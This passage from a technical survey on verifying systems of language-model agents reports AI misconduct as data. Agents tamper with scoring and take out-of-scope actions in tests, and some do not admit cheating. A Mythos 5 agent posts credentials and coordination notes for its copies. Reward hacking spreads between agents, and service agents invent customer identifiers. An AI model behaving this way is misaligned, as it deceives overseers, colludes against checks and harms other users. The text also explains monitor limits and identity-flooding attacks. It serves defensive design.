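A designer who assumes at most t deviators needs to know roughly how often AI agents deviate. The best available figures concern cheating on tasks. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing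 a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan recorded cheating in 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate.

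If each of n agents deviates independently with probability p, the chance that at least one deviates is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for groups of 10 and 100 agents, along with the smallest t for which the chance of more than t deviators is below 1 percent.

| Model | Rate p | At least one deviator among 10 | t for 10 agents | At least one deviator among 100 | t for 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
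| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 1 | 55% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 2 | 98% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | 3 | Over 99.9% | 15 |

Even with the best model, a group of 100 agents is more likely than not to contain a deviator, so a system that a single deviator can ruin is unsuitable for groups of this size. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, t would have to be 9 for a group of 10, which is almost the same as assuming that the other agents may do anything.

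These numbers can determine whether a protocol is usable. Abraham and colleagues require n > 3k + 3t to replace a trusted mediator with private conversations. With ten agents and k = 1, this condition holds for t = 2, the value for Claude Fable 5.2, but not for t = 3, the value for Gemini 4 Neon.

However, cheating on a task is only a proxy for deviating against other agents. Many of the cheats deceived a scoring system without harming any co-player. And an agent that is honest about its work might still exploit a rival in a negotiation, where nobody has told it not to. The t deviators in t-immunity also include agents that choose the most harmful action at the worst moment, while most cheats are shortcuts.

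The rates also vary with the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI counted a run in its hacking evaluations as cheating if the model tried an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve its goal. All five models tested cheated in some runs, at rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4 (茄子, *最新安全评估报告*, 2026). If ten agents each cheated independently at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 12.6 percent, the probability that at least one would cheat is 74 percent. The models did not always admit to cheating when the researchers asked.

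### Copies that deviate together

The calculation assumes that agents cheat independently, which is hard to justify when they are copies of one model. A model that cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also has an average rate of 0.8 percent. If 100 copies face that scenario, about 20 will cheat, while none will in any other scenario. The average alone cannot distinguish this model from one that cheats rarely in every scenario, although the two require very different values of t.

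Copies of a model may also try to cooperate. iTnews reports that during AISI's July tests, one Mythos 5 agent deliberately posted the login details of its GitHub account where other agents running the same test could find them, and later left instructions for coordinating. A designer who treated these agents as separate saboteurs would have underestimated what they could do, because they were trying to form a coalition.

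Cheating can even spread between agents that have no plan to cooperate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to pass a test.

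In the largest experiment, Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the other 191, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share cheating on the first problem reached 30 percent after a few rounds. That is about 57 agents, more than fifty times as many as a designer who planned for one saboteur would have allowed for.

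Catching cheating did not stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheating solutions, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When these agents posted messages about the faulty test in the networks, cheating stayed at 12 percent instead of reaching 30 percent.

The effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate cheat successfully. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it begins.

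A verifier is safest treating all copies of a model as a single coalition that may deviate together. The same applies to different models that read each other's work. If a system of 100 agents runs on only two models, the verifier would then test whether the system stays safe when all copies of either model deviate, which may be 50 agents or more.

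## Verifying AI agents in open environments

A language-model agent produces text, and other software turns it into actions such as sending a message, changing a database or running a program. To check a system of such agents with ATL, Strategy Logic or an equilibrium checker, a modeller must first describe what each agent can do, what it observes and how it can affect the others.

### Building a model of the agent

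A list of actions is reliable only if software outside the language model enforces it. If the shared machine accepts only "request" and "wait", an agent cannot gain a third action by writing something else. An agent that can run code and use the internet, as Mythos 5 could in AISI's tests, has no such short list.

An agent observes its context window, the text the language model receives before producing its next output. The window holds instructions, messages and the results of earlier actions, but usually not the other agents' reasoning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that this is a setting of imperfect information, where ATL model checking is undecidable for agents with perfect recall. A fixed-size context window limits an agent's memory, which makes the problem decidable in principle if the agent cannot store notes elsewhere. But with a vocabulary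 of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), even a 1,000-token window has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents.

When the opponents are language-model agents and the defence is ordinary software, there is no need to model what the agents observe, because a worst-case guarantee holds whatever they see.

The third part of the model is the interface between agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents and describes six kinds of interaction that an attack can pass through: admission to the system, messages, stored information, delegated permissions, group decisions and monitoring. In one attack it cites, text from an outsider passes through honest specialist agents until it reaches an agent with a privileged tool. A model without messages between agents would not include this attack.

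### Unrestricted choice and learned behaviour

No practical method converts the billions of weights in a large language model into a strategy that a model checker can analyze. The simplest substitute is to assume that the agent may take any available action at every step. AgentVerify, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, does this by placing the language model inside a finite-state machine. Wherever the language model makes a decision, the machine has a transition for each possible choice, and the model checker checks them all.

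This method is sound for safety properties. The runs that the checker examines include all of the agent's real runs, so if none of the examined runs breaks the property, the agent cannot break it either. The result still holds if the developer changes the prompt or the language model, as long as the available actions stay the same.

But the method does not take the agents' past behaviour into account. The check fails even if the real agents have taken turns perfectly for years, because three unrestricted agents can break the shared machine in round 1.

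A model learned from past behaviour can be more precise. ProbGuard, another system in the survey, uses recorded runs to estimate a Markov chain, which gives the probabilities of moving between states. During a new run, it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state and warns if this is too high. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms. It also reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent, while they still completed 80.4 percent of their tasks.

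However, past runs may not include the behaviour that matters. If 1,000 recorded runs contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one violation. This estimate also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and a hostile co-player has an incentive to create situations the agent has not met. AgentGuard, a system outside the survey's main set, updates its model while the agent runs. This helps with gradual changes, but its model can reflect a new kind of behaviour only after that behaviour has happened.

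For irreversible harm, such as breaking the shared machine, it is better to assume that other agents may take any available action. A learned model of their behavior is more useful for deciding when to call a human supervisor, because a missed warning then removes one of several layers of protection.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Only two verify multi-agent systems. One checks how a language model assigns tasks to factory robots, using LTL on a single automaton that represents all the robots. The other, AgentVerify, uses CTL, a temporal logic about possible continuations of a run. Neither study uses ATL or an equilibrium concept, so neither shows what a coalition can enforce or how agents with their own goals would respond.

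The survey's main search ended in May 2026, and when the researchers repeated it in September, they found ten relevant earlier works they had missed. The verified systems in the survey handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while long software tasks can take hundreds.

Longer plans can be checked when developers fix the workflow in advance. AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows in its evaluation, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent violated a rule about human approval. But most agents choose each step as they go, so there is no complete graph to check beforehand.

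### Translating requirements into formulas

People usually write safety requirements in English, and someone has to turn them into formulas. Language models can do this, but their formulas often look correct and mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, described planning problems in PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1 percent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right in 34.2 percent.

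In a separate test with LTL, accuracy was 44.4 percent without human help and 86.1 percent when a person could clear up ambiguities. The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so their figures can't be used to judge which language is easier. Current models may do much better than GPT-4o. Any remaining errors are dangerous because a model checker can correctly prove the wrong formula and report that the system is safe.

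ATL adds another source of error, because the translator must also work out which agents act together. Take the sentence "Agents 1 and 2 can keep the machine intact." It has two possible translations:

- ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬broken, if the agents do it together.
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬broken ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G ¬broken, if each can do it alone.

On the three-agent machine, the first formula is true and the second is false.

In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) created what they believe is the first dataset for this task. Two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements with matching ATL or ATL* formulas, deliberately including ambiguous sentences. When a sentence about several agents can be read as applying to them jointly or separately, the dataset includes a formula for each reading.

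The best specially trained model, which is small enough to run on a company's own computers, translated 84 percent of test sentences correctly. The best commercial model, given a few examples, reached 86 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the answers because its verdicts agreed most closely with those of human experts. The strongest commercial models were the worst judges because they rejected too many correct formulas that differed in form from the reference answer.

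At 86 percent accuracy, a list of ten requirements would have only a 22 percent chance of containing no mistakes if errors were independent, so a person still has to review the formulas. Dantas and colleagues suggest making this easier by generating two translations, searching for a model in which one is true and the other false, and using the difference to correct the translation. For the sentence about agents 1 and 2, the shared machine is such a model. The user only has to say whether agent 1 should be able to protect the machine without help from agent 2.

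### Letting a language model search for strategies

Errors by a language model do less damage when a reliable program can check its answers. Aruta and colleagues use this approach for Natural ATL, in which strategies are short lists of rules. The language model receives a game and a formula and proposes a strategy for the coalition, which a model checker then tests. If the strategy fails, the language model can try again using the checker's feedback.

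The researchers built a collection of 4,211 games, including some in which the coalition has no winning strategy. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the system was correct in 92 percent of cases. It handled games with up to 50 states, coalitions of up to 11 agents and complexity limits of up to 100, where listing all possible strategies would be infeasible.

If a strategy passes the check, this proves that the coalition can enforce the formula, however the strategy was found. If the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist. The method is therefore well suited to finding a defence. When it is used to search for attacks, any attack it finds reveals a real weakness in the model of the system, but finding none does not show that the system is safe.

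### Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A runtime monitor checks each action before it takes effect and blocks those that break a rule. Because its decisions depend only on what has happened so far, it can enforce safety properties, such as never opening a file without permission, but not liveness properties, such as eventually finishing a task.

The monitor also has to intervene early enough, because blocking the last step before a collision is useless if the car is already going too fast to stop. The backward search for ATL finds all the states from which the monitor can still keep the system safe. The monitor must then block every action that could lead out of this set, even if the action itself causes no harm.

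*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how monitoring affects customer-service agents. The agents handled simulated airline and retail requests under written rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. They ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the monitored version, the same model also served as the monitor. It could reject a proposed action and explain why, but after three rejections in one turn the system let the last proposal through.

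The monitor intercepted 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking actions in the retail tasks. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks correctly without breaking a rule. The table compares agents without a monitor to agents whose monitor knew the rules.

| Model and task | Completed, no monitor | Completed safely, no monitor | Completed, monitor | Completed safely, monitor |
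|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was just as low or lower without a monitor, so the table does not support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduced it. The agents were already poor at following the rules, and blocking their mistakes did not teach them a correct way to finish.

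The main violation was inventing information. In one retail task, a customer was reluctant to provide identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. GPT-OSS-20B invented or misused identifiers in 93.7 percent of its retail runs. That rate is hard to reconcile with a monitor that stops 94 percent of all violations, so the 94 percent probably covers mainly violations the monitor could recognise.

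More attempts would hardly have helped. The system reached the limit of three rejections in just 28 runs, and only one of these succeeded. Monitoring also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

Sah and colleagues recommend using ordinary code instead of the language model's judgement for some checks. For example, code could reject any customer number that did not appear in an earlier database result. This check would have stopped many of the invented identifiers, but it could not detect a customer using someone else's real details.

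A monitor can also guide an agent towards a permitted action instead of only blocking a forbidden one. Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues also reviewed, uses an SMT solver to restrict the language model's output as it is generated. In tests with GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Enforcement therefore need not lead to completion rates as low as those in the study by Sah and colleagues. Stronger models may also recover better from a blocked action, which that study did not test.

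### When the number of agents is unknown

In an open environment, agents may join, leave or never appear. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced module checking in the 1990s for systems whose environment can restrict what happens next. The model contains system states and environment states. In an environment state, the environment may disable any of the possible next steps, as long as at least one remains. The system passes if the property holds whichever steps the environment disables.

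Suppose a help desk can answer a difficult question only if a specialist agent joins the conversation. In the full model, some continuation always leads to an answer, so ordinary model checking confirms that an answer remains possible. Module checking also considers an environment in which the specialist never joins. No continuation then leads to an answer, so the property fails.

Module checking and ordinary model checking give the same result for a requirement that every run must meet, such as G ¬broken. Disabling steps only removes runs, so it cannot create a new violation. A safety check that allows every action, including doing nothing, therefore already covers agents that stay away. For CTL formulas that require some good continuation to exist, module checking can take exponentially longer than ordinary model checking.

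Module checking still needs a finite model with a place for every possible participant. Parameterised verification removes this limit by checking whether a property holds for any number of agents built from the same template. This covers infinitely many systems, but checking a few small ones is sometimes enough. A number c is a cutoff if a property that holds in all systems with up to c agents also holds in all larger ones.

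The classic example is a ring of identical processes that pass a token in one direction. A process may enter its critical section only while it holds the token. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved cutoffs for such rings in the 1990s. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives a cutoff of 2 for properties of each process and 3 for properties of neighbours. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) gives a cutoff of 4 for properties of any two processes.

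Mutual exclusion is a property of two processes:

G ¬(criticalᵢ ∧ criticalⱼ) for all i ≠ j.

Four processes are enough because any two processes in a ring, even a ring of a million, divide the others into at most two groups, one on each side. Each group affects the pair only by receiving the token, keeping it for a while and passing it on. A single process can do the same, so the pair and one process for each group reproduce everything that can affect whether the formula holds. If mutual exclusion holds in rings of two, three and four processes, it holds in every larger ring.

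This result holds only if every process keeps passing the token on and the token carries no information. If the token can carry even a single bit, even safety properties become undecidable. The formula also must not contain the operator X ("next"), because it can be used to count the agents (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*).

The main obstacle in an open environment is that the cutoff applies only to copies of the template. A saboteur that keeps or ignores the token is not such a copy. The modeller could allow every process to take any action, but mutual exclusion would then fail with just two processes.

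Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied cutoffs to multi-agent systems and to properties about what agents know, and added the method to MCMAS. Their *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (2016) examines what coalitions can enforce when the number of agents is unknown. The problem is undecidable in general, but they solved it for a special class of systems by counting how many agents are in each local state instead of tracking each agent separately. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) covers systems that agents can join and leave during a run. This problem is also undecidable in general, but their tool MCMAS-OP solves it for one class of systems and gives a partial method for another.

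The agents in a system may not know how many of them there are. *Synthesizing safe coalition strategies* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar, 2020) proves that an algorithm can decide whether such a group has a joint strategy that keeps the system safe. The problem is PSPACE-hard and solvable in exponential space.

If the agents sharing the machine are numbered, they can follow a simple strategy of this kind. Agent 1 requests in all odd rounds, agent 2 in every second remaining round (2, 6, 10, …), agent 3 in every second round after that (4, 12, 20, …), and so on. However many agents there are, no two request in the same round, and the machine serves each of them infinitely often. But two agents that use the same number will request in the same rounds.

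### Limits on malicious agents when identities are free

Many safety results assume that only a limited share of the agents is malicious. Yang and colleagues argue that such a limit is incomplete unless rules on admission and identity determine who counts as a participant. In some systems, agents can create new agents during a run, so the share of malicious ones can change.

When nobody colludes for profit, Abraham and colleagues' condition for replacing a trusted mediator with private conversations is n > 3t, where n is the total number of agents and t is the number that may be malicious. Suppose there are seven honest agents and one attacker who registers m identities. The condition becomes 7 + m > 3m, which holds for up to three identities and fails for four. Recruiting more honest agents helps only if identities are hard to obtain, since the attacker can break the condition with half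 as many identities as there are honest agents.

Measured cheating rates cannot fill this gap, because they do not show how many copies of a model one person will run.

Yang and colleagues note that agents can fail together because they share a model, a prompt or a source. Identity checks do not address this problem either.

### A gate for the shared machine

A gate between the agents and the shared machine can provide safety without assuming anything about who takes part. It assigns each round to one registered identity, forwards at most one request from that identity, and drops all other requests.

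The safety proof uses the invariant that the machine is intact. This is true at the start. In each round the machine receives at most one request, and it breaks only if it receives two or more, so it is still intact in the next round. G ¬broken therefore holds on every run. The proof does not depend on the agents' goals, observations, memory or number.

With three agents and a fixed rota, the gate also lets agent 1 guarantee on its own that it is served infinitely often (⟨⟨1⟩⟩G F served₁), because it can request in each of its own rounds and no other agent can interfere. Without the gate, even two agents together could not guarantee this. Unlike fines, the gate works against agents that do not care about money.

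The guarantee holds only if agents have no way to reach the machine except through the gate, and the gate finishes each round before starting the next. Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control a participating agent from those who control shared infrastructure. The proof covers any number of attackers who control agents but none who control infrastructure, since an attacker who controls the gate can forward two requests at once.

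Safety does not require identifying who is behind a request, because one request per round is harmless whoever sends it, but fair service does require it. If the rota gives each identity one round in turn, and one actor registers 98 identities alongside two honest agents, that actor gets 98 of every 100 rounds and each honest agent gets one.

The formula G F served₁ does not detect this problem, because agent 1 is still served infinitely often even if the actor doubles its number of identities after each cycle and agent 1 waits longer every time. A requirement such as "agent 1 gets at least one round in every ten" would detect the unfairness. If new identities can join the current cycle, the actor can add one in every round, so that the cycle never ends and agent 1 is never served again.

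If the gate instead assigns rounds by the schedule described for numbered agents, agent 1 keeps half of all rounds however many identities join later. But an actor who registers the first ten numbers gets more than 99.9 percent of the rounds, and an honest agent with number 11 gets one in 2,048.

To protect fair service, the operator has to control admission, for example by verifying that each identity belongs to a different person or company. Requiring a deposit for each identity is easier but protects less, since an actor who can afford 98 deposits can still get 98 of every 100 rounds.
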